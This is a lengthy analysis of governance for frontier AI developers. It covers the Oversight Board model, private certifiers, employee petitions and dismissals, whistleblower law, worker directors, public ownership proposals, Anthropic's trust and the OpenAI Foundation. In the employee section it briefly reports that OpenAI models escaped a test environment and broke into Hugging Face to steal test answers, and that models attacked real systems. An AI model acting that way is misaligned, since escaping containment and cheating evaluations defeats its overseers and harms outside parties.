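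By July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, written by two board members (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026). By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. That is a respectable record for advice, but the figure gives minor adjustments and major reforms equal weight, and Meta may have been more willing to accept the easier ones.

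A case from Cambodia shows the difference between a ruling and a recommendation. In January 2023 the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. The board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend him.

Critics have objected to the board's narrow remit from the beginning. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek did so in *What Kind of Oversight Board Have You Given Us?* (2020), when users could appeal only if Facebook had removed a post. Users can now also challenge posts that Meta leaves up, but the board still can't order changes to the algorithms that determine what people see, or to the advertising business behind them.

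The board also depends on Meta for information. When the board reviewed Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook in 2021, Meta declined to answer seven of its 46 questions. Later that year, The Wall Street Journal revealed that a program called cross-check had shielded millions of prominent users from the normal rules. The board complained that the company had not been "fully forthcoming" about the program.

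Meta can also rewrite the rules the board applies. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking program and loosened its policy on hateful speech. Three months later the board criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily, without saying whether it had studied their effect on human rights. If the trust runs low, Meta will decide whether to add money.

### What AI companies could copy

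Yoshino and Lemos argue that AI needs laws, but that by the time legislators respond to one technology, companies will have moved on to the next. They want AI companies to set up independent bodies that can bind them on specific decisions and must publish their reasons. Members would come from around the world, serve fixed terms and be removable only for good cause. The members would apply standards that the company can't change at its convenience, such as international human rights law.

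Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust falls short of this because its trustees serve one-year terms, its governing agreement isn't public, and shareholders can override it in ways few outsiders understand. But the trust's appointees now hold a majority on Anthropic's board, so they could in principle influence any decision the company makes, which is more power than the Oversight Board has ever had at Meta.

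Yoshino and Lemos have an interest in the board's reputation, though they call it a work in progress. Their model suits some AI decisions better than others. A similar board could hear a complaint that a chatbot's answer broke the company's model constitution, and its ruling could guide later answers. But while Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, nobody can undo an attack on a water system, so to protect the utility's manager, a board would have to rule before the launch, for instance on whether the developer had followed its own safety framework.

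Speed would then be a problem. Meta's board normally allows 90 days for a case. It has introduced faster reviews, and in late 2023 it decided two cases about the war between Israel and Hamas within 30 days. A developer with a six-week launch plan could fit in a 30-day review if it gave the board the test results on the first day.

### Licensed overseers and limited liability

A developer might accept outside oversight more readily if it got something in return. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that government authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and a certified developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for careless or wrongful harm) over what customers do with its models. The private bodies would compete on cost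 and methods, under government supervision.

Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. He also wants overseers to examine whole companies, because developers now update their models almost every week and rules tied to a particular model soon go out of date. Examining whole companies would help outsiders, since an overseer could look at models that the company never releases. The overseer could also withdraw its certificate, which would expose the developer to lawsuits, but the developer could still launch the model if it accepted that risk.

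Competition among overseers could lower standards. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Ball's plan includes safeguards against falling standards, but they would work only if officials noticed a lax overseer in time.

If criminals used a certified model to wreck the utility's pumps, its manager would have much less chance of winning damages from the developer. She might struggle to win them today, so she could still gain more from better precautions than she lost. But she would have no part in writing the standard that replaced her lawsuit. American nuclear law offers a fairer bargain. It limits what a reactor operator must pay after an accident, but makes operators contribute to a shared fund for victims.

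### A name on every decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues start with a smaller step, which a company could take without waiting for a law or for its rivals. They ask everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do when they disagree?
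- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

In a proper answer, the organisation names a person, gives a date, and includes a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It also describes a stop it has used or tested, or admits that none exists.

They also want developers to record each important decision before acting on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse course. Someone would later add the outcome. An outside supervisor would read the whole record. The public would get a summary that named the person who decided but not those who objected, so that a junior employee could object safely.

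In the water utility case, the record might show that a tester asked for trials on industrial control systems and that a named executive refused because the trials would delay the launch by three weeks. The record wouldn't stop the launch, but an executive who knows her name will appear beside the refusal may order the trials. After an attack, the company could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen it.

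A company that took only this first step would write both the record and the summary, and no outsider could check that they matched. Embedded evaluators could make that check with little extra access. Another worry is that executives who expect blame will refuse every risk, including sensible ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues respond that a review should judge whether the executive disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, whatever the outcome.

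They would later add a contract giving an outsider the power to stop a developer, and then a law to make it permanent. They compared fifty older mechanisms, including football referees and missile inspections, and found that almost every one began as a single rule. That is encouraging, but they chose familiar institutions, so the list probably leaves out many first steps that never developed further.

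### Who appoints the overseers, and what they can stop

| Design | Who appoints the overseer | Who can dismiss it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Nothing |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | OpenAI, at the latest when a pilot ends | Nothing, though Transluce can appeal to a committee that can halt a release |
| Meta's Oversight Board | The board selects members and the trustees appoint them | The trustees, for misconduct only | Meta's decision on a particular post |
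| Ball's private overseers | The government authorises them and the developer picks one | The government, or a developer that leaves | The developer's protection from some lawsuits |
| Published decision records | Nobody at first, later a contract or law | — | Nothing until an outsider gets a power to stop |

Meta's board is the hardest to dismiss, but it makes the least important decisions. Meta could accept an independent board because losing a case affects only one post. A body that could block a frontier model might cost a developer billions of dollars, so few companies are likely to create one voluntarily and protect it from dismissal.

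### Do experts represent affected people?

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of representation. Representatives may have authority from the people they represent, be accountable to them, or resemble them. They may also act in those people's interests and respond to their wishes. METR's staff probably try to act in the public's interest, but the public didn't authorise them and can't remove them. The Oversight Board's members come from many countries, so they resemble Meta's users a little more closely, but the users can't vote them out either.

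So far, these experts mostly inform affected people. Their information is enough when the question is whether a model can break into a pump controller. But an evaluator has no mandate to decide how long to delay the release, however well she understands the model.

Experts also choose which harms to look for. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that outside assessments could neglect the harms that most affect people, or do more to protect companies. OpenAI's assessors are focusing on whether its models behave as intended and its safeguards work. This is a sensible start, but it won't reveal how long a small utility needs to replace its software.

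Affected people could come closer to having a representative if they chose one of the experts themselves. Associations of utilities and hospitals could nominate an embedded evaluator, pay her from a shared fund, and replace her if she served them badly. Secrecy would limit what she could tell the associations, but she would know to ask about old pump controllers and could tell them whether the developer's answer satisfied her.

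## What power do employees have over their companies?

Employees can refuse to work on a launch, and they often know things that evaluators have to ask about. An embedded evaluator who wants to know whether anyone tested a model on old pump controllers will probably ask the engineers who ran the tests. Employees are also affected by a developer's decisions, which shape their jobs, their wealth and, if the most worried of them are right, their chances of survival. This year some of them signed petitions, funded a rival to their president's political cause or resigned in public, and three lost their jobs in a dispute over safety work. Their effect on what executives say and pay for is clearer than their effect on what the companies build.

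### Why companies listen to their staff

Few people know how to train a frontier model, so a developer that loses many of them at once can't easily carry on. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft's chief executive offered a job to anyone who did. Fortune (2023) concluded that the employees' threat ended the attempt to remove Altman, who returned within five days.

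OpenAI's employees have used their power more forcefully than the staff of any other AI company, and they used it to defeat a board whose stated duty was to humanity. The board had explained itself badly, so the employees had a fair complaint. But they also had money at stake, because a planned share sale would have valued the company at about $86 billion. Employees who hold shares stand to lose money if a delay lowers the share price.

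Employees of frontier AI developers also differ from the wider public. They earn far more than most people, live near a handful of cities, and have chosen to build this technology. People who think nobody should build it rarely take these jobs. Employees share everyone's interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but they have no special claim to speak for a translator who loses work to their model.

Employees' leverage may also shrink. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Anthropic said in research published in June that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code added to its codebase. If models take over most AI research, a walkout by engineers will delay the next model less. Employees would then have the least leverage when AI was building its own successors, the situation that worries many of them most.

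Leaving has another drawback, which the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The people who care most about a problem tend to leave first, and those who remain complain less. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI partly over safety and founded Anthropic in 2021. Their departure created a developer that takes catastrophic risk more seriously, but also a strong competitor to OpenAI.

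### A petition that executives signed

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. About a week later, employees of several developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

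A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* from its release day, 28 July, lists 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The number from OpenAI later reached 394, according to three former employees. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an early estimate that the signatories made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff. These percentages are rough because the workforce sizes came from LinkedIn. A much larger proportion of senior researchers signed.

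The signatories disagreed about what should happen next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

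The text had support from company leaders. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, both companies endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names. Some may value their privacy, but this suggests that many employees see a risk in speaking publicly even when their chief executive agrees with them.

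Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to the petition. The petition probably contributed only a little, since both companies were investigating models that had attacked real computer systems and had good reason to pause anyway. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time.

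Companies can also take back what they concede. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. Lee (2026) reported that a year later, employees of Google and OpenAI were petitioning against mass surveillance and weapons that can kill without human oversight.

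### How staff made OpenAI's president back down

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, the campaign fund that later spent heavily against Alex Bores. The fund announced that the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Brockman called the gift personal, but some employees saw it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. An employee told Transformer that staff pressed OpenAI's head of global affairs to explain the company's links to the fund at a tense meeting in May (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*).

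On 1 June OpenAI published a statement that no outside political group spoke for it. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, reports that the chief strategy officer previewed it to staff that day. Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to donate more. According to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, he never announced this publicly, and it became known only when The New York Times obtained the message.

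By mid-July, seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a fund that supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026).

This is the clearest case of employees changing a leader's behaviour this year. The employees wanted something specific, and Brockman could grant it without hurting OpenAI's business. His concession made less difference to politics, because Leading the Future also had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Employees would find it much harder to win a six-month delay to a model, which would cost OpenAI revenue and could let Anthropic move ahead.

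### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned in early September after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure the companies were under, though he didn't call it fake. He was easier to believe because he left two months before his equity would have vested. He told Axios, for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

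Two people still at Anthropic backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Both could say this and keep their jobs, which counts in Anthropic's favour.

Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits it with bringing three senators with opposing views on AI behind one bill. The New York City Council's speaker then asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October, The Straits Times reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

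Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for pacing, and he and Altman made promises about access for evaluators. The timing suggests that Coxon added to the pressure on them. But Amodei gave other reasons, and his plan was detailed enough that work on it probably began before Coxon left.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. That reply is too general to show that his departure changed anything.

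### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out, but gave no details of what each had done.

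The three gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni:

- Korbak was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He says he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, which means that people can follow a model's reasoning by reading it. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
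- Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. She says the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked, and that she reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

They also deny leaking to the press. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) adds that OpenAI told Korbak it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, and that Balesni believes they were fired for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

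Outsiders can't tell who is right. A developer must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and privacy may limit what it can say about them. But OpenAI made the accusation, investigated it and decided the penalty, so its conclusion alone shouldn't settle the matter. Its foundation's safety committee could have asked an independent reviewer to examine the evidence and publish a short finding. Even if the accusation was right, colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong will probably be more careful about talking to evaluators.

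Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to stop models becoming harder to monitor, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI brought in its four assessors in November, though it had promised this before the dismissals. It also wrote some rules for the assessors' conversations with staff, but these were restrictive.

### What the law protects

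In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI made departing staff promise never to criticise the company or lose their vested equity. OpenAI then dropped the practice. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many dangers of AI involve nothing illegal. They wanted a way to raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and the freedom to go public if that failed.

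Since January, California's frontier AI act, SB 53, has barred developers from punishing certain employees for reporting that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who reports, and tell directors about the reports every quarter.

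| Law | Who can use it | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| New York's general labour law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body |
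| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act, since August 2026 | The employer or an authority, and the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025 | Employees and contractors, current or former | Lawbreaking, security flaws, or a failure to respond to a serious danger | A manager, a regulator or Congress |

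SB 53 leaves out most of the people and conduct in this year's disputes. Coxon trained models and probably wasn't responsible for managing safety incidents. Korbak may well have qualified, but METR isn't among the recipients the act lists, so the act doesn't clearly protect what he told METR. It also doesn't protect social media posts. The European directive does allow public disclosure if an authority has failed to act in time or the danger is imminent, which is close to what the 2024 letter requested.

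California's threshold for catastrophe is also high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. If a tester learns that a model can disable the pumps of one small town, the harm may be too small to count. She would have a better case if her employer had skipped a test it promised in its published safety framework, because breaking that promise can violate the act.

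Anthropic's employees have another way to raise concerns now that its shares are publicly traded. Listed companies must tell investors about serious risks, and federal law protects employees who report that their company has misled investors. Employees who sign petitions have less protection. Federal law covers workers who act together over pay and working conditions, but probably not those who protest only about a product's danger to the public.

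### Worker directors and works councils

Whistleblower laws protect employees after they have noticed a problem, but give them no part in the company's decisions. In Germany, staff at a workplace with at least five employees can also elect a works council, which the employer must inform and consult on many matters. On some subjects, including software that could monitor staff, the employer needs the council's agreement or a ruling from an arbitration panel, but the council can't veto a product.

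Employees also elect some members of the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses a company's top managers. They elect a third of the members in companies with more than 500 employees and half in those with more than 2,000. In the larger companies, shareholders can still outvote employees because they can choose the chair, who has a second vote to break a tie.

At a frontier developer, a director elected by employees would see unpublished test results and could question the chief executive, who couldn't dismiss her. She would have to keep most of what she learned secret, even from the people who elected her. The other directors could outvote her if she were the only employee-elected director, but a group of employee-elected directors with half the votes could block some decisions.

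Works councils are harder to adopt in the United States because the law bars employers from setting up or funding a body that deals with them over pay, hours or working conditions, a rule meant to prevent sham unions. A staff council that considered only whether models are safe for the public might fall outside the ban. Employees could also elect a director if the company changed its bylaws or charter.

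### What studies of German boards found

In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining used a change in German law to measure the effect of worker directors. Until August 1994, even small stock corporations had to give workers a third of the board seats. The reform exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept the rule for most existing ones. The researchers compared corporations founded shortly before and after the change, and checked the results against limited liability companies, which the reform didn't affect.

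Worker directors didn't raise wages and had no clear effect on profits. Companies that had them invested more in buildings and equipment and outsourced less work. The higher investment contradicts the common fear that owners will stop investing if workers share control.

Earlier research by Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid was less favourable. *Capital, Labor, and the Firm* (2004) found that large companies where workers held half the board seats traded at a 31 per cent discount to those where workers held a third. But the companies with half were generally bigger and may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence that the board structure caused the discount. It still suggests that investors may react differently to workers holding half the seats than to them holding a third.

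Worker directors also seem to look after workers. E. Han Kim, Ernst Maug and Christoph Schneider found in *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism* (2018) that when an industry had a bad year, skilled employees were better protected from layoffs at companies where workers held half the board seats, but unskilled employees were not. The skilled employees accepted wages about 3.3 per cent lower in return.

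Judging by these results, a minority of worker directors probably wouldn't drive investors away, though an AI company might object that they would. But the studies measured wages, jobs and investment, not whether worker directors protect people outside the company. More investment could even worry people who want AI development to slow down, since a frontier developer would spend much of it on computing power.

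Volkswagen is a discouraging example. Workers' representatives held half the seats on its supervisory board while the company fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software to cheat emissions tests. The representatives may not have known about the cheating, but neither their seats nor their interest in the company's reputation protected the people who breathed the fumes.

Frontier AI employees differ from car workers in ways that both help and hinder oversight. Many of them already worry publicly about harm to outsiders, and they understand the product better than most directors do. But they also hold shares, and because they can easily find another job, they may care less about the company's long-term future. A director they elected might therefore press hard for a safety test but resist a long delay that hurt the share price.

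A director elected by the company's engineers would still be useful to the manager of the water utility. If an executive refused to allow three weeks of tests on industrial control systems, a tester could take the matter to the director, who would understand it and could demand an explanation. But she would answer to the engineers at the next election, in which the manager would have no vote.

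## Would shared ownership give the public control?

The water utility's manager can now buy a vote at a frontier developer. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November and that its shares closed at $88.91 on the 20th. Each ordinary share carries one vote, but the company's October filing gave its seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder questions, so her vote can't change the result on those questions when the founders agree. Some politicians want the public to own a much larger part of the AI companies. How much say that would give people depends on control rights, which are the votes and appointment powers that come with ownership and are separate from a share of the profits.

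Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founders hold 10 with ten votes each, and other investors hold 90 with one vote each, which makes 190 votes in all. The government then buys 50 of the one-vote shares for a public fund. The fund now owns half the company and receives half of any dividend, but it casts only 50 of the 190 votes, about 26 per cent. The founders, who own a tenth of the company, cast 53 per cent and can outvote the fund even if every other investor sides with it.

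### Half the stock of every large AI company

On 18 June, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would tax any company with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robots. The company would pay in newly issued shares, which would go to a sovereign wealth fund (an investment fund that a government owns). The fund would end up with half of every class of shares, including those with extra votes. For example, a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and hand them over, according to *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank.

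In the example, the company would issue 10 more ten-vote shares and 90 more ordinary ones.

| Owner | Profits if the fund buys 50 ordinary shares | Votes | Profits under Sanders's bill | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10% | 53% | 5% | 26% |
| Public fund | 50% | 26% | 50% | 50% |
| Other investors | 40% | 21% | 45% | 24% |

With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any resolution that needed a majority. It would also win most elections for directors unless everybody else united against it. It would need those directors, because shareholders don't vote on whether to train or release a model.

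An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the fund's votes and choose its directors. The president would appoint the seven commissioners, with the Senate's approval, from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House draw up. One would represent labour and another public safety or national security, and no more than four could belong to the same party. Commissioners couldn't own shares in AI companies, or work for one until five years after leaving the commission. The directors they chose would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even at the other shareholders' expense.

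Shared ownership would give the commission real decision-making power. The commission could order its directors to give utilities eight weeks' notice of a dangerous model, and if those directors held a majority on the board, they could dismiss a chief executive who refused. But a utility's manager would have no right to a hearing before the commission, and people outside the United States would get no votes or money.

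*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, argues that Americans "must have the ability to slow [AI] down". But one clause in the bill makes that harder by forbidding the commission to vote its shares in competing companies in any way that has the effect of coordinating how they compete. The commission could slow OpenAI or Anthropic alone, but if it imposed the same limit on both, either company's other shareholders could argue that it had broken the law. Amodei's plan for pacing faces a similar problem under competition law.

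The bill is unlikely to pass under Republican control, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), though President Trump has also talked about giving the public a stake. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to committee the day Sanders introduced it. It will lapse in January, when the current Congress ends, if it hasn't passed.

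The voluntary version would be much smaller. Fortune (2026) reported industry estimates that companies might donate 1 to 5 per cent of their stock to a "Public Wealth Fund", an idea OpenAI proposed in April. If the fund in the example held three ordinary shares, it would cast 3 of the 190 votes. Anthropic has separately pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Such donations could pay for useful things such as wage insurance for translators, but they would not change who controls the companies.

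### What 69 per cent of Americans supported

The widely reported finding that 69 per cent of Americans support Sanders's idea comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). Verasight, a polling company, questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June and named no outside sponsor. A random half of the sample, 849 people, read that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Of these, 21 per cent strongly supported the proposal and 48 per cent somewhat supported it. The other 841 read the same question with Sanders's name in it, and 64 per cent supported the proposal.

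The margin of error for each half is about four points, so the gap between the two versions could be due to chance. The gap between parties was larger. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 82 per cent of Democrats and 59 per cent of Republicans supported the unnamed senator's proposal.

Respondents had to choose a side because the question had no "don't know" option. The bill's text came out on the first day of the survey, so few can have known much about it. In the same survey, 35 per cent said they weren't sure who should have the final say in safety disputes between the government and AI companies, a question that did allow that answer. An older poll on a different proposal also suggests that opinions are not firmly held. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) found 36 per cent in favour of a federal wealth fund, 37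 per cent against and 27 per cent unsure. Only 10 per cent could say what a sovereign wealth fund was.

Verasight's question also left out the votes, the commission and the effect on existing shareholders, whose stake in each company would be halved. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, raises the objections that the plan would violate property rights and discourage investment. Most people probably heard a question about sharing wealth, which is popular on its own, as JUST Capital reports in *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*. Neither poll shows that Americans want seven presidential appointees to help run OpenAI.

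### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Two frontier developers already give control rights to people who are supposed to look beyond the shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), this form lets directors pursue the interests of people "materially affected by the company's conduct" as well as those of shareholders. The utility's customers fit that description well. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and in a listed company they need at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A public pension fund could easily meet that threshold, but the manager could not with her single share.

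The trust, Anthropic's own addition, holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic. In October the trustees were Neil Shah, a global health specialist who chairs the trust; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. The fifth seat was vacant.

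The trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors, but its hold on the board is weaker than that majority suggests. A board committee can object to the trust's choice for one of the four seats, or to that director's removal without cause, and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's staff, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), which summarises TechCrunch's reporting. The founders elect the other three directors. So the trust and the founders can each count on three seats, and the staff may decide who fills the seventh. In October one of the trust's seats was also empty, which left its appointees with three of the six sitting directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the chief executive could break a tie under the charter in force before the listing.

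Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop some company decisions. For example, it must approve some of Anthropic's risk reports. But according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), Anthropic's filing denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. If they disliked a launch, they would mostly have to persuade the directors or replace them. Because the trust's agreement is secret, outsiders cannot list all the trust's powers.

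The trust has used its power to appoint directors, most recently in April, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. There is no public record of it removing a director or stopping a model.

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies and counts votes in the usual way, new investors can't use it unless the founders agree, because the founders' 50.1 per cent doesn't shrink when the company sells more ordinary shares. The stock market listing therefore protects the trust from new investors but makes it more dependent on the seven founders, two of whom, Dario and Daniela Amodei, run the company.

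However, The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) says Anthropic will probably spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it loses billions. Directors will see a delayed launch hurt the share price within minutes. In Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when the public benefit is expensive.

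Sanders's bill might weaken the trust by accident. It would give the fund half of every class of shares, and the trust's class has only one share. Read literally, the bill would make Anthropic issue a second share to the fund. The trustees and the commission would then have equal votes on the same four directors.

### The OpenAI Foundation

Unlike the public fund that bought 50 ordinary shares, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has sole power to appoint the company's directors and can dismiss them at any time. It has this power even though it held about 26 per cent of the company's stock after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, which outside groups had pressed state officials to change.

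The foundation's directors choose their own successors, and most of them also sit on the company's board, so they largely oversee themselves. Its Safety and Security Committee is more independent because its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the committee is known to have used its power over releases, although the public doesn't know which models it delayed or why.

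In September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, to its board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at about 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. His appointment makes it hard to argue that OpenAI fills the committee with people who will tell it what it wants to hear. But he also asked the world to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify, and the committee publishes little that outsiders could use to judge its own behaviour.

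The nonprofit used its greatest power when its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but employees forced his return by threatening to leave. Halting a single release would be easier to defend, especially if the committee explained the danger in public.

### Golden shares, councils and cooperatives

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* collects designs that developers could adopt without waiting for Congress. Some would give employees more votes, as the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks did in 2021 with a class of staff shares that carry ten votes each. Others would bring in outsiders. A stakeholder council of experts and members of the public could hold a board seat or have powers defined by contract, as Meta's Oversight Board does. "Evaluation juries" of specialists could score the severity of a model's social harms when a company's own tests were inconclusive.

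The project's other ideas concern the company's purpose. A perpetual purpose trust, like the one that has controlled the clothing company Patagonia since 2022, owns voting shares to serve a mission. The project warns that such a trust is hard to add once existing shareholders can resist, and hard to finance in a company that loses money. Frontier developers generally lose money and already have shareholders who could resist.

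A golden share looks more practical. It gives its holder a veto over a few named decisions and usually no share of the profits. The US government took one in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of the company's sale to Nippon Steel. Within months, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration said it would use its veto.

An association of water utilities could hold a golden share in a frontier developer. The company's charter might bar it from releasing a model able to take over industrial control systems until the association has had eight weeks' notice or agreed to less. The association would gain nothing from a faster launch, and it couldn't interfere with anything else. Of the ownership designs, this one suits the utility's manager best. But a developer would have to give a veto to people who have invested nothing, and no frontier developer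 has offered that.

Cooperatives go furthest in sharing ownership, because members own the business and usually have one vote each. *Shared Code* gives the example of Visa, which began as a Bank of America product and later became a company owned by its member banks. The banks trusted the network because no rival controlled it. The Associated Press started in a similar way among newspapers.

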